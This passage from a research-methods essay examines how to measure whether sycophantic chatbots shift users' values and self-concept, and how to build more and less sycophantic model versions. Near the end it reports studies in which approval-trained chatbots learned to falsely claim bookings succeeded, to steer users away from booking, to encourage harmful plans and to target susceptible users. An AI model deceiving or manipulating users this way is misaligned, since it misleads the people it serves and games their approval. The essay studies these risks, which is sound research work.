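Right after the conversations, the chatbot groups had moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the reading group (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the movement came from self-enhancement. The centred scores for self-transcendence fell, mainly because people's average rating of all items rose. The raw ratings for self-transcendence changed little, so participants had not reported caring much less about others.

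In the third round, which took about six minutes, everyone gave advice on a new dilemma without any AI. By the end, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The chatbot groups had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the reading group's rise of 0.11 accounted for about a third of the narrowing. All four groups finished somewhat further towards personal values than they had started, so without the reading group the researchers might have mistaken the remaining movement for a lasting effect of chatbots.

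A small lasting effect remains possible. With 50 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 points between two chatbots, so it would probably have missed a lasting shift of 0.2 points.

The cause of the temporary shift is also uncertain. Participants who talked to a chatbot spent about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the text, and thinking longer about a conflict between oneself and others may itself have contributed to the shift. How much participants liked or trusted their chatbot did not reliably predict how far they moved, so researchers can't use such ratings to identify who was influenced.

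Using a different third of the questionnaire in each round kept people from repeating remembered answers, but the thirds produced different scores. In a preliminary study, 100 people completed all 57 items, and their scores for openness and self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points depending on which third the researchers used, which is about as large as the effect of the chatbots. If everyone had taken the thirds in the same order, scores would have seemed to change between rounds even if nobody's priorities had. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by varying the order between participants and adjusting for it in the analysis. A months-long study that uses shortened forms has to do the same.

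The experiment also showed that the spread of scores can change even when the average returns to normal. By the third round, people in the chatbot groups varied less than people in the reading group in how sharply they separated important values from unimportant ones. This difference is hard to interpret because it arose partly from the reading group becoming more varied. But because sycophancy may push people in opposite directions, a drift study should compare the spread of scores as well as their averages.

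### A shift that remained after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting change, but in moral judgments of particular acts rather than in general goals. The researchers recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through online advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

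Participants rated eight acts and talked to a chatbot for five minutes after each rating. The chatbot tried to change their judgment of four of the acts, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. After each conversation they rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot argued for one or the other at random.

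| Acts | People | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for severity | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and liked both about equally.

These results come from few people, especially for severity, because many participants had rated none of the relevant acts below 5. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect only large effects. After they removed two outliers, their overall comparison of persuasion with neutral conversation at two weeks gave *p* = 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so a few different answers could have made the result non-significant.

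Another possible explanation is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more typical one. Suppose Nadia would normally rate the teacher at 6.5 but chooses 8 today. In two weeks she will probably be back near 6.5, whatever a chatbot tells her. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a lower rating when the first was high and a higher rating when it was low, so it always pushed ratings in the direction they tend to move anyway. An average over all the neutral cases does not show this movement, because the falls in high ratings offset the rises in low ones.

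The researchers therefore split the neutral cases by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had tried to change them, so regression to the mean is a poor explanation of the immediate effect. The evidence for leniency was weak, however (*p* = 0.045).

The result at two weeks is less certain. By then, the high ratings in the neutral cases had also fallen, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between persuaded and neutral cases had narrowed, which casts doubt on their claim that the effect grew stronger. A better test, which they do not report, would take persuaded and neutral cases that started equally high and compare how much their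 ratings changed from first to last.

The repeated questions make the result even harder to interpret. Participants judged the same eight acts each time, so after two weeks they may have remembered their previous answer, or what the chatbot had said about that teacher. New scenarios could have shown whether the change extended beyond those acts. It did not reliably extend even to how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved, since the overall difference between persuasion and neutral conversation on that question had disappeared after two weeks. A change in general values was also unlikely from the start, because the chatbot often argued for leniency in one case and severity in another with the same person.

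Neither experiment tested sycophancy. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to take sides, and had every participant open with the same neutral question so the chatbot could not just agree with an opinion. The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues argued against the participant's first judgment, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy.

A sycophantic chatbot would push high ratings higher, while regression to the mean would pull them down, so regression would hide the chatbot's effect rather than create a false one. Suppose Nadia's rating would have fallen from 8 to 7 without flattery, but falls only to 7.5 with it. She would appear to have become more lenient, even though flattery made her harsher than she would otherwise have been. Only a comparison with people in the other arm who also started at 8 would reveal this.

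A value score taken straight after a chat cannot show drift. Rahman and colleagues found a moderate change in value priorities using a validated questionnaire, but most of it was gone within minutes. They would have missed this reversal if they had stopped after the second round. In a trial with daily use, even a score taken before the day's first conversation may include some effect of the previous day's conversations, so the decisive measurement is the one after the washout.

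### Telling change from noise

Scores also change when people's values have not. *Test–retest reliability* is the agreement between two measurements of the same people, taken so close together that their values can hardly have changed in between. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) had people put ten of Schwartz's values in order twice within minutes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

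Liang and colleagues had 101 people rank ten values by dragging them into a list, twice within a few minutes and with no treatment. Tau between the two rankings averaged 0.47, which means that about 12 of the 45 pairs of values swapped order. The top position changed in 54% of cases and the sixth in 81%. If half the participants in a drift study had a new most important value after six months, that would therefore be no more change than Liang and colleagues found.

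Agreement was higher, at 0.69, among 100 people who used *best–worst scaling*, in which they repeatedly saw five or six of the values and picked the most and the least important. Agreement also depended on wording. It was 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best–worst scaling among participants who saw the same descriptions both times, but 0.31 and 0.41 among those who saw a value described differently the second time, for example as "helpful, honest, forgiving" instead of "benevolence". A long study should therefore keep its wording fixed. Best–worst scaling also prevents people from rating everything as important, though that version of the study took participants about nine minutes, compared with five for ranking.

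Scores also tend to be steadier for values a person cares about more. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) used best–worst scaling with 2,875 Australians and repeated it two years later. The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.55 across 20 values. For power over money and other resources, it was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 around the 20th. The pattern was not clear for care for close others or security, two of the values participants held most important. A shift in the score for a value a person prizes is therefore usually better evidence of change than an equal shift for one she hardly cares about.

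Power and achievement, the values that flattery seems most likely to affect, may be among the harder ones to measure. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, they had the lowest correlations of all nine values over one year, at 0.45 and 0.47. The correlation for achievement was much higher in the Australian study, at 0.61 over two years, so the choice of questionnaire may matter considerably.

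Noise is a particular problem for anyone who wants to say whether one person has changed. In Rahman and colleagues' preliminary study, scores from different thirds of the PVQ-RR correlated at 0.79 on average, and in the main study the standard deviation of the personal-versus-social score was 0.84 at the start. If that score is as consistent as the four groups it combines, the typical random error in a single measurement is

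0.84 × √(1 − 0.79) = 0.38 points.

The error in the difference between two measurements is √2 times the error in a single measurement, or 0.54. A person's score has to change by more than 1.96 × 0.54, about 1.1 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Nadia's change from −0.43 to 0 is well below that threshold. The full questionnaire is more precise because it has three times as many items. With a reliability of 0.90, the threshold falls to about 0.7 points, which is still larger than her change of 0.43.

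In a large trial, random errors mostly cancel out in the averages, but they also increase the spread of scores. This makes the same change smaller in standard deviations, so detecting it takes a larger sample. Schwartz gives an average reliability of 0.72 for the 19 narrow values, based on how well the three items for each value agree. At that reliability, a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be measured as 0.20 × √0.72 = 0.17, and the number of people needed per arm rises from 392 to about 545. The four broad groups are more reliable, so they make better main outcomes unless a study has a specific reason to expect a change in one narrow value.

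### When the questions or the yardstick change

A questionnaire can be reliable and still give a false result if people come to understand its items differently. *Measurement invariance* means that the items measure the same thing in the same way at every wave and in every group. Statisticians test for it with a model in which each answer has three parts:

answer = starting level + weight × value + noise

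Researchers cannot observe a value directly, so they estimate it from the answers that depend on it. The weakest level of invariance, *configural*, requires the same items to belong to the same values each time. *Metric* invariance also requires equal weights, so that a one-point change in the value has the same effect on an answer each time. *Scalar* invariance adds equal starting levels, which researchers need to compare averages safely.

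Questionnaires often fail to measure values in the same way across groups. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes a large European survey that used a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Researchers could separate only seven values in all countries, and those reached metric but not scalar invariance, so differences between countries' averages might not be meaningful. In a drift study, differences between January and June, or between the two arms of a trial, might not be meaningful for the same reason.

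Suppose a sycophantic chatbot has told Nadia for months that anyone who objects to her plans is being oversensitive. One PVQ-style portrait describes a woman to whom it is important "never to annoy anyone". In January, Nadia takes this to mean not being rude. By June, she takes it to mean never doing anything an oversensitive person might dislike, so she lowers her rating by 0.9, although she is as careful as ever not to hurt people. Her score for the value, which is the average of three items, falls by 0.3.

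A test of invariance can detect when many participants have reinterpreted an item in the same way, because their answers to the other two items for that value will not have changed. The researchers can then drop the item or let its intercept vary between waves. But if all three items have changed meaning together, the answers look like those of people whose values have changed. Short forms with one item per value don't allow comparison between items for the same value, which is a good reason to use the full PVQ-RR in a long study. Randomization cancels out the error if people in both arms reinterpret the item equally, but not if the sycophantic chatbot caused the reinterpretation.

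*Response shift* usually refers to a change in the standards people use to rate themselves. In January Nadia compares herself with her colleagues at the hospital and marks 5 for a portrait of someone who values making her own decisions. By June she has met freelancers who would give up almost anything for their independence. She now compares herself with them and marks 4, although independence matters more to her than it did in January. The personal-versus-social score corrects for a change in standards that raises or lowers every rating equally, but not for one that affects a single value.

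One remedy is to have participants rate their earlier selves again at the end of the study. If Nadia now gives her January self a 3, then by her present standards she has risen from 3 to 4, whereas her original answers suggested a fall from 5 to 4. This method relies on her memory, and a chatbot that has praised her personal growth for months might well lead her to underestimate how independent she used to be.

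A better check uses fixed descriptions of other people. At every wave, participants read about the same fictional nurse, who has turned down a promotion to keep control of her working hours, and rate how much independence matters to her. The description stays the same, so if a participant's rating falls from 5 to 4, their standard has probably risen by about one point. A trial would need such descriptions only for the few values its main result depends on.

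### Checks beyond self-report

Researchers can also observe what people are willing to give up. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, participants made nine choices about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger, and one option in each choice gave the participant the most points. If a drift study paid out the points as money, being generous would cost participants money. To test how much Nadia values independence, researchers could offer her £10 for an hour of assigned tasks or £8 for an hour of tasks she picks herself. They could vary the difference to find out how much pay she would give up to make her own choices.

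Choices like these depend on more than values. After resigning from the hospital, Nadia may need the extra £2 and take the assigned tasks even though she values independence more than ever. The link between values and behaviour also varies in strength. Lake and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the importance people gave to tradition correlated at 0.63 with their traditional behaviour a year later among those near the 90th percentile of importance, but at only 0.22 among those near the 10th. Paid choices are therefore a weak test of values that a participant cares little about.

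Friends and relatives can provide another check by filling in the questionnaire as they think it applies to the participant. Lake and colleagues argue that people have the best access to their own thoughts and feelings, but recommend repeating their study with acquaintances' reports. Such reports are about as stable over time as self-ratings.

Informant reports are especially useful here because Nadia's brother has not been talking to her chatbot, so it is unlikely to have changed how he reads the items or what he compares her with. If he doesn't know which version she used, his expectations about sycophancy can't influence his answers. But he observes what she says and does, not her motives. If she talks about freedom all spring, he may report a change in her values when only her topics of conversation have changed. He may also miss a real change that she keeps to herself. His report is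 most informative when he describes specific choices he has seen her make, such as turning down a secure job.

With so many measures, some may differ between the arms by chance. If researchers tested 19 independent values at the 5% level and none had changed, they would have a 62% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. They should therefore name one main measure in their preregistration and use the others to check it.

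## How can a change in self-concept be measured?

Flattery is more likely to change what Nadia believes about herself than what she values, because it is mostly about her. If a chatbot tells her that she has a rare talent for business and she believes it, her self-concept has changed. Her values would change only if she also concluded that success in business matters more than she had thought.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for a model's excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

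People also use chatbots to work out who they are. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, distinguishes factual self-knowledge from self-narratives, the stories people tell about who they are and who they are becoming. She argues that users can now develop these stories with a chatbot, and that they risk deferring to its version and losing touch with reality. Nadia, for example, might come to see herself as an entrepreneur whom a timid employer has held back for ten years. Osler's argument is about what could happen, and everyday experience also corrects people's stories about themselves. A freelancer who finds no clients soon has reason to doubt her business ability.

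A study needs separate measures of self-concept partly because a change in self-concept can distort value scores. On the PVQ-RR, Nadia rates how much she resembles a person to whom independence matters. If a chatbot has told her for months that she is a free spirit, she may give a higher rating because she now sees herself as independent, even though she would give up no more pay or security for independence than before. Researchers can check for this by also asking her how independent she is. If that rating rises with her value score but her paid choices stay the same, they should doubt that her values have changed.

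### Five kinds of questions

The items in this table are illustrative. A trial would use published questionnaires where they exist, such as the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale and the Self-Concept Clarity Scale.

| Measure | Illustrative item | What a higher score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the average person | "How intelligent are you compared with the average person your age?" | She rates herself higher, or the average person lower |
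| Comparison with known others | "Rate the judgment of yourself and three colleagues" | The gap between her and these people has grown |
| Self-esteem | "I am content with the person I am" | She likes herself more overall |
| Self-concept clarity | "My picture of myself hardly changes from week to week" | Her self-beliefs seem more definite and stable to her |
| Intellectual humility | "Even my firmest opinions may be mistaken" | She considers herself readier to be wrong |

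"The average person" is a vague standard, so researchers should ask Nadia to rate that person separately. Named colleagues are a more specific standard, but a chatbot that takes her side in every office quarrel may lower her opinion of them. If she keeps rating her own judgment at 70 out of 100 while her ratings of her colleagues' judgment fall from 65 to 55, the gap grows from 5 to 15 points even though she thinks no better of herself.

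Self-esteem is a person's overall opinion of themselves. A user could decide that she is brilliant at business and still dislike herself, so a trial that measured only self-esteem might miss a large change in one belief about herself.

Flattery could raise or lower self-concept clarity. A chatbot that repeats the same compliments may give a user a more definite picture of herself, while one that agrees with whatever she says about herself each day may leave her with contradictory pictures. Greater clarity also doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. Osler, writing about self-tracking apps, cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that the pleasant feeling of understanding something can stop people from inquiring further, even when the feeling is mistaken.

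Intellectual humility is hard to measure by self-report because it is flattering to think of oneself as open-minded. If a chatbot praises a user for her willingness to question herself, her humility score may rise while she becomes more stubborn. Researchers could also ask her to estimate a quantity, show her a well-informed stranger's different estimate, and let her revise her own. The size of her shift towards the stranger's estimate would indicate how she treats disagreement in practice.

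### A higher opinion or a less accurate one

None of these questions shows whether Nadia's opinion of herself is correct. If she rates her business skills higher in June than in January, she may have become vain, or she may have spent the spring learning about tax. Researchers can distinguish the two with a test that has known answers. Nadia answers 20 questions on tax and bookkeeping and then estimates how many she got right. Her error is

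overestimation = estimated score − actual score.

Suppose that in January she estimates her score at 13 and is right, and that in June she estimates it at 17. If she scores 17 in June, her opinion of herself has risen and is still accurate. If she scores 13 again, she now overestimates herself by four questions. Her answers to a self-esteem questionnaire might be the same in both cases.

Flattery can also make people more accurate. Suppose Nadia underestimates her score by three questions, a colleague estimates his correctly, and flattery then raises both estimates by three. Nadia is now right and her colleague is three too high, so the average size of their errors is unchanged even though both estimates rose. A study should therefore report the direction of people's errors as well as their size.

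Luck affects the results of a short test. Someone with a 65% chance of getting each question right will score 13 out of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about two questions, so overestimating their score by four is weak evidence about that one person. In an arm of 400 people, luck shifts the average score by only about 0.1 questions. Participants have to take the test without a chatbot, and each round needs new questions of equal difficulty. They also shouldn't learn their scores until the study ends, since a disappointing result could undo the effect the researchers want to measure.

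The number-rule task that Batista and Griffiths used also had a known answer, but people's confidence was about a puzzle rather than their abilities in general. A trial of self-concept would ask about both kinds of confidence. Traits such as warmth or generosity have no known answer to check against, so researchers have to rely on the views of people who know the participant.

### Judgments about a single conflict

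Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a person in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's behaviour. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. Neither variation reliably changed the effect of approval on participants' judgments.

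In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The instructions, described in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), had one version of the model treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treat them as the opposite. Afterwards participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves.

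| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences are the average after approval minus the average after disapproval. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received approval, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

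Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic advice can distort people's perceptions of themselves, but this goes further than what they measured. They measured feeling right, which is a judgment about one case, and willingness to repair, which is an intention. A man can become sure he was right to leave a friend off a guest list without thinking himself a better person. Only the item about changing aspects of oneself comes close to measuring self-concept, and the researchers averaged it with the other two items.

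The experiments also do not show how much of the difference came from flattery, because they had no neutral group. Participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval, so these were not used as a comparison. The difference of 1.04 in the live chat could therefore come largely from people feeling less right after a chatbot had condemned them. It is also unclear who judged the real conflicts more accurately. The imagined conflicts could be compared with the forum's verdict, and approval moved people away from it.

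Participants gave all these ratings in the same session as the chat or the reply. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to ask about the conflict before the conversation and again weeks later. To test whether it extends to self-concept, they would also have to ask participants about conflicts they never discussed with the chatbot, and about how fair or considerate they are in general.

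A follow-up would also require a different debriefing. At the end of the live-chat session, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance and was not a real judgment of their behaviour, so a follow-up weeks later would measure what remained after that correction. Postponing the debriefing would solve this but leave people misled about a real quarrel while they might still be deciding whether to apologise. A compromise would be to tell everyone at the start that some chatbots in the study are more agreeable than others.

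### Political opinions and ratings against the average

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which involved 3,285 people, come closer to measuring self-concept. Hedrih (2026) describes their designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, a news account of the preprint.

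In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, a second with a chatbot told to validate their views, and a third with a chatbot told to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

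Talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated two components of sycophancy. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views became, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot could therefore validate users less without influencing their opinions less. A study of self-concept should separate the same components, because praise may matter more for people's beliefs about themselves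 than for their views on gun control.

The comparison with the average person is the most relevant result here because it measures a self-belief, whereas extremity and certainty concern political opinions. Since the conversations were about politics, a higher rating for empathy suggests that validating a person's opinions can also affect what they believe about themselves. However, the good mood that follows a pleasant conversation could raise this rating too.

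Random assignment also makes the groups about equally intelligent on average, and a short chat about abortion does not make anyone more intelligent. If flattered people rate their own intelligence higher than the control group rates its own, the gap therefore does not reflect a difference in intelligence. The flattered group's ratings could still be more accurate if the control group underrated itself. The argument is weaker over several months, because confident people may take on harder work and improve, so a long trial needs a test of ability.

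These are effects of a single brief conversation. To show lasting change, researchers would have to repeat the same self-ratings after a washout. The effect may not last, since tests after three weeks of use have found no clear change in people's intellectual humility or their tendency to overrate themselves.

### Trait ratings before and after a chat

A chatbot might also influence users' self-concept through its own manner, without saying anything about them. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 92 adults in the United States. Participants rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. Twelve were positive, such as generous and confident, and eight were negative, such as selfish and vain. Participants then talked to GPT-4o for an average of nine minutes. Half chose from personal topics,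 such as an accomplishment they were proud of, and half from impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Afterwards, they all rated themselves again.

The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the scale 100 times and averaged its answers. They scored each of the 20 traits from 0 to 1 and added up the differences between a participant and the chatbot to get the distance between them. Among people who discussed personal topics, the distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, an average of about 0.018 per trait. Among the others it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not a reliable change. Participants in the personal group also became more similar to each other. Only 28% of that group said they had noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

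The net movement towards the chatbot was 1.3 points, which is small compared with how much the answers varied. Across all participants, ratings changed by an average of nearly 8 points per trait, in either direction, between the two questionnaires.

Li and colleagues interpret the movement as alignment with the chatbot's personality, but everyone in the study talked to a chatbot with the same personality. GPT-4o's ratings were low on every negative trait and fairly high on every positive one, so anyone who came to see themselves more positively would have moved towards the chatbot on most traits, even if its personality had no influence on them. Participants' average ratings fell on all eight negative traits, by 3.8 points on average, and rose on eight of the twelve positive ones.

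The two explanations predict different changes for traits on which participants already rated themselves clearly more favourably than the chatbot. Alignment with the chatbot should lower those ratings, while a better opinion of oneself should raise them. Of the four such traits, average ratings rose slightly for generous and organised and fell slightly for affectionate and loyal. None of the changes exceeded 2 points, so they don't show which explanation is right.

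People may also come to believe the favourable picture of themselves that they present to others. *Self-presentation of extraversion shifts all the Big Five personality traits*, a preregistered study of 89 Japanese undergraduates, reports that people who presented themselves as extraverted then rated themselves more favourably on other broad traits. Telling a chatbot about one's proudest accomplishment is a similar form of self-presentation. This could explain why only personal topics had a reliable effect, even if the chatbot itself had no influence.

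This experiment clearly measures a self-belief, but participants reported it just after the chat, and Li and colleagues describe the changes as short-term shifts. A stronger study would randomly assign people to chatbots with different personalities, including a reserved one, and have another group write about the same personal topics without getting a reply. If the chatbot's personality matters, people who talk to the reserved one should come to see themselves as more reserved, and still do so several weeks after their last conversation.

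## How should the more and less sycophantic versions be made?

Researchers can make a more and a less sycophantic chatbot by giving one model different instructions, altering its internal activations while it runs, or training two copies with different rewards. The first two methods induce flattery directly, so they can test whether flattery changes people. Testing whether approval optimization changes people requires training one copy with users' approval as a reward and the other without it.

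### Different instructions for one model

The easiest method is a system prompt. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a single snapshot of GPT-4o from November 2024. All versions had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to the participant's views. One prompt was enough to make the sycophantic version. The neutral version took more work, because the model tends to agree with users even when not told to. The researchers had the model write an answer, then used a second call to a language model to remove any remaining validation. They made a third, challenging version by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in their reasoning.

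Anyone who can pay for API access to a commercial model can instruct it to be more or less sycophantic, and participants get a model as capable as the one they use at work. But an instruction can change more than the amount of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their sycophantic version gave less prosocial and more self-focused advice than their other versions. If a participant reads self-focused advice for six months and comes to care more about achievement, the cause may be the advice rather than the praise. To isolate the effect of praise, researchers would have to keep the recommendations the same and vary only the praise around them.

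The second call may also shorten the neutral answers, delay them or remove useful detail. Researchers could put the sycophantic answers through a second call that only rephrases them, so that both versions have the same delay and a similar risk of losing detail.

### Adding a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the activations, to the next. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

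steered activations = original activations + λ × vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose. At zero the model is unchanged, and a negative λ pushes its behaviour in the opposite direction.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as showing personality, simulated emotion and a personal interest in the user. They assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a distant one. Training adjusted the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. The team trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model (anyone can download its internal parameters), and chose one that changed the behaviour strongly while leaving the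 text coherent. The training ran on eight H200 chips, which a well-funded university group could rent.

Steering gave finer control than prompting. One unit of steering strength (λ) raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while an equivalent step in a written prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Steering was also harder for users to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot mid-conversation to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, the prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points and the steered model by less than 0.25. However, that test used λ = ±1.5, and steering may be easier to override within the ±1 range used in the later trials. If participants can override it by telling the chatbot to stop agreeing with everything, they could no longer be using the version they were assigned without anyone noticing.

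Steering also has side effects. Most scores on 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's between λ = −1 and 1. But the vector was meant to change relationship-seeking, and the sycophancy score also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. A trial with this vector therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy. A vector for sycophancy would need training pairs that match in warmth, length, accuracy and hedging and differ only in unwarranted agreement. Researchers would still have to check whether it changed warmth.

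Steering requires access to a model's internals, so researchers can't use it on most commercial models unless the developer helps. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their model was several orders of magnitude smaller than the most advanced systems.

### Training with and without approval

In the third method, researchers train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, for the same number of steps and with the same rewards, except that one copy is also rewarded for answers that users are likely to approve of. Han and colleagues trained their three versions this way, varying only the weight on predicted hearts.

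Each training run took 256 H100 chips one to two days, or roughly 6,100 to 12,300 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a run would cost about $18,000 to $37,000. Two runs with identical settings can turn out differently by chance, so a trial should have several models of each kind. Training three models with the approval reward and three without would cost about $110,000 to $220,000.

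The feedback is harder to obtain than the computing power. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at one heart per thousand messages. Only a developer with a popular product has such data. Outsiders could use public preference data, clicks from their own volunteers or simulated users, but the result would apply only to approval from that source, which may reward flattery much more or much less than approval from ChatGPT's users does.

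Approval training also has unplanned effects on style. Han and colleagues kept average length within about 2% of the baseline by making sure that answer length had little effect on their predictor's scores. Other features are harder to control. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one test, the developers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

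How much such side effects matter depends on what the trial is testing. If it is testing the effect of prompted flattery, extra warmth confounds the result. But in a trial of approval optimization, warmth that comes from the approval reward is part of the treatment. If hearts make a chatbot more cheerful and the cheerfulness changes Nadia's values, the change is approval-induced, even though sycophancy did not cause it.

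An approval reward can also increase sycophancy indirectly, by weakening the influence of other rewards. OpenAI believes the changes in its April 2025 update together reduced the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To measure this effect, researchers could train another copy with an equally weighted reward for something unrelated to approval, such as tidy formatting. If that copy also became more sycophantic, the weaker influence of the other rewards would explain part of the increase.

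The training should also resemble what developers do. Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and they tend not to rate early clarifying questions, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. The team used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers, then trained on the best ones. A trial that rewards predicted thumbs-ups directly might therefore overstate the effects of a more careful developer's methods.

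### What a model may learn from approval

A prompted version flatters in the ways its instructions describe, but a model trained on approval can learn ways to please users that nobody had in mind, and these may affect people differently from open praise. The best-known evidence for this concern is a 2024 study by Williams and Carroll, who had a chatbot talk to simulated users. A small language model played most of these users and also gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot.

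In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over several rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who would reward encouragement. The study began with a safety-trained, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. It also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

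The most worrying finding for a drift study is that the chatbot singled out susceptible users, even when they were only 2% of the total. If approval optimization mainly changes how a chatbot treats dependent people, a prompt that makes it flatter everyone equally does not reproduce that change. But the researchers may have made susceptible users unusually easy to recognise by giving them backgrounds that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. They report that the result held when they did not tell the model that these users were gullible. They also acknowledge that another setting, in which harmful choices led to good experiences, was unrealistic.

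Later work with real users supports the general concern more than the specific one about targeting. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, a strategy that few prompt-writers would have thought of. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% without the approval reward to 2.8% with the largest weight on that reward. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative feedback differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A feedback predictor can exploit this difference by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer. Neither result shows a deployed chatbot singling out susceptible people.

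### Combining approval training with a correction

Developers who notice flattery will try to remove it, so a study should also test what remains afterwards. Williams and Carroll tried two remedies. In the setting with harmful plans, adding safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

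A trial could therefore use four versions:

- **A:** no approval reward and no correction
- **B:** approval reward, no correction
- **C:** no approval reward, followed by the correction
- **D:** approval reward, followed by the correction

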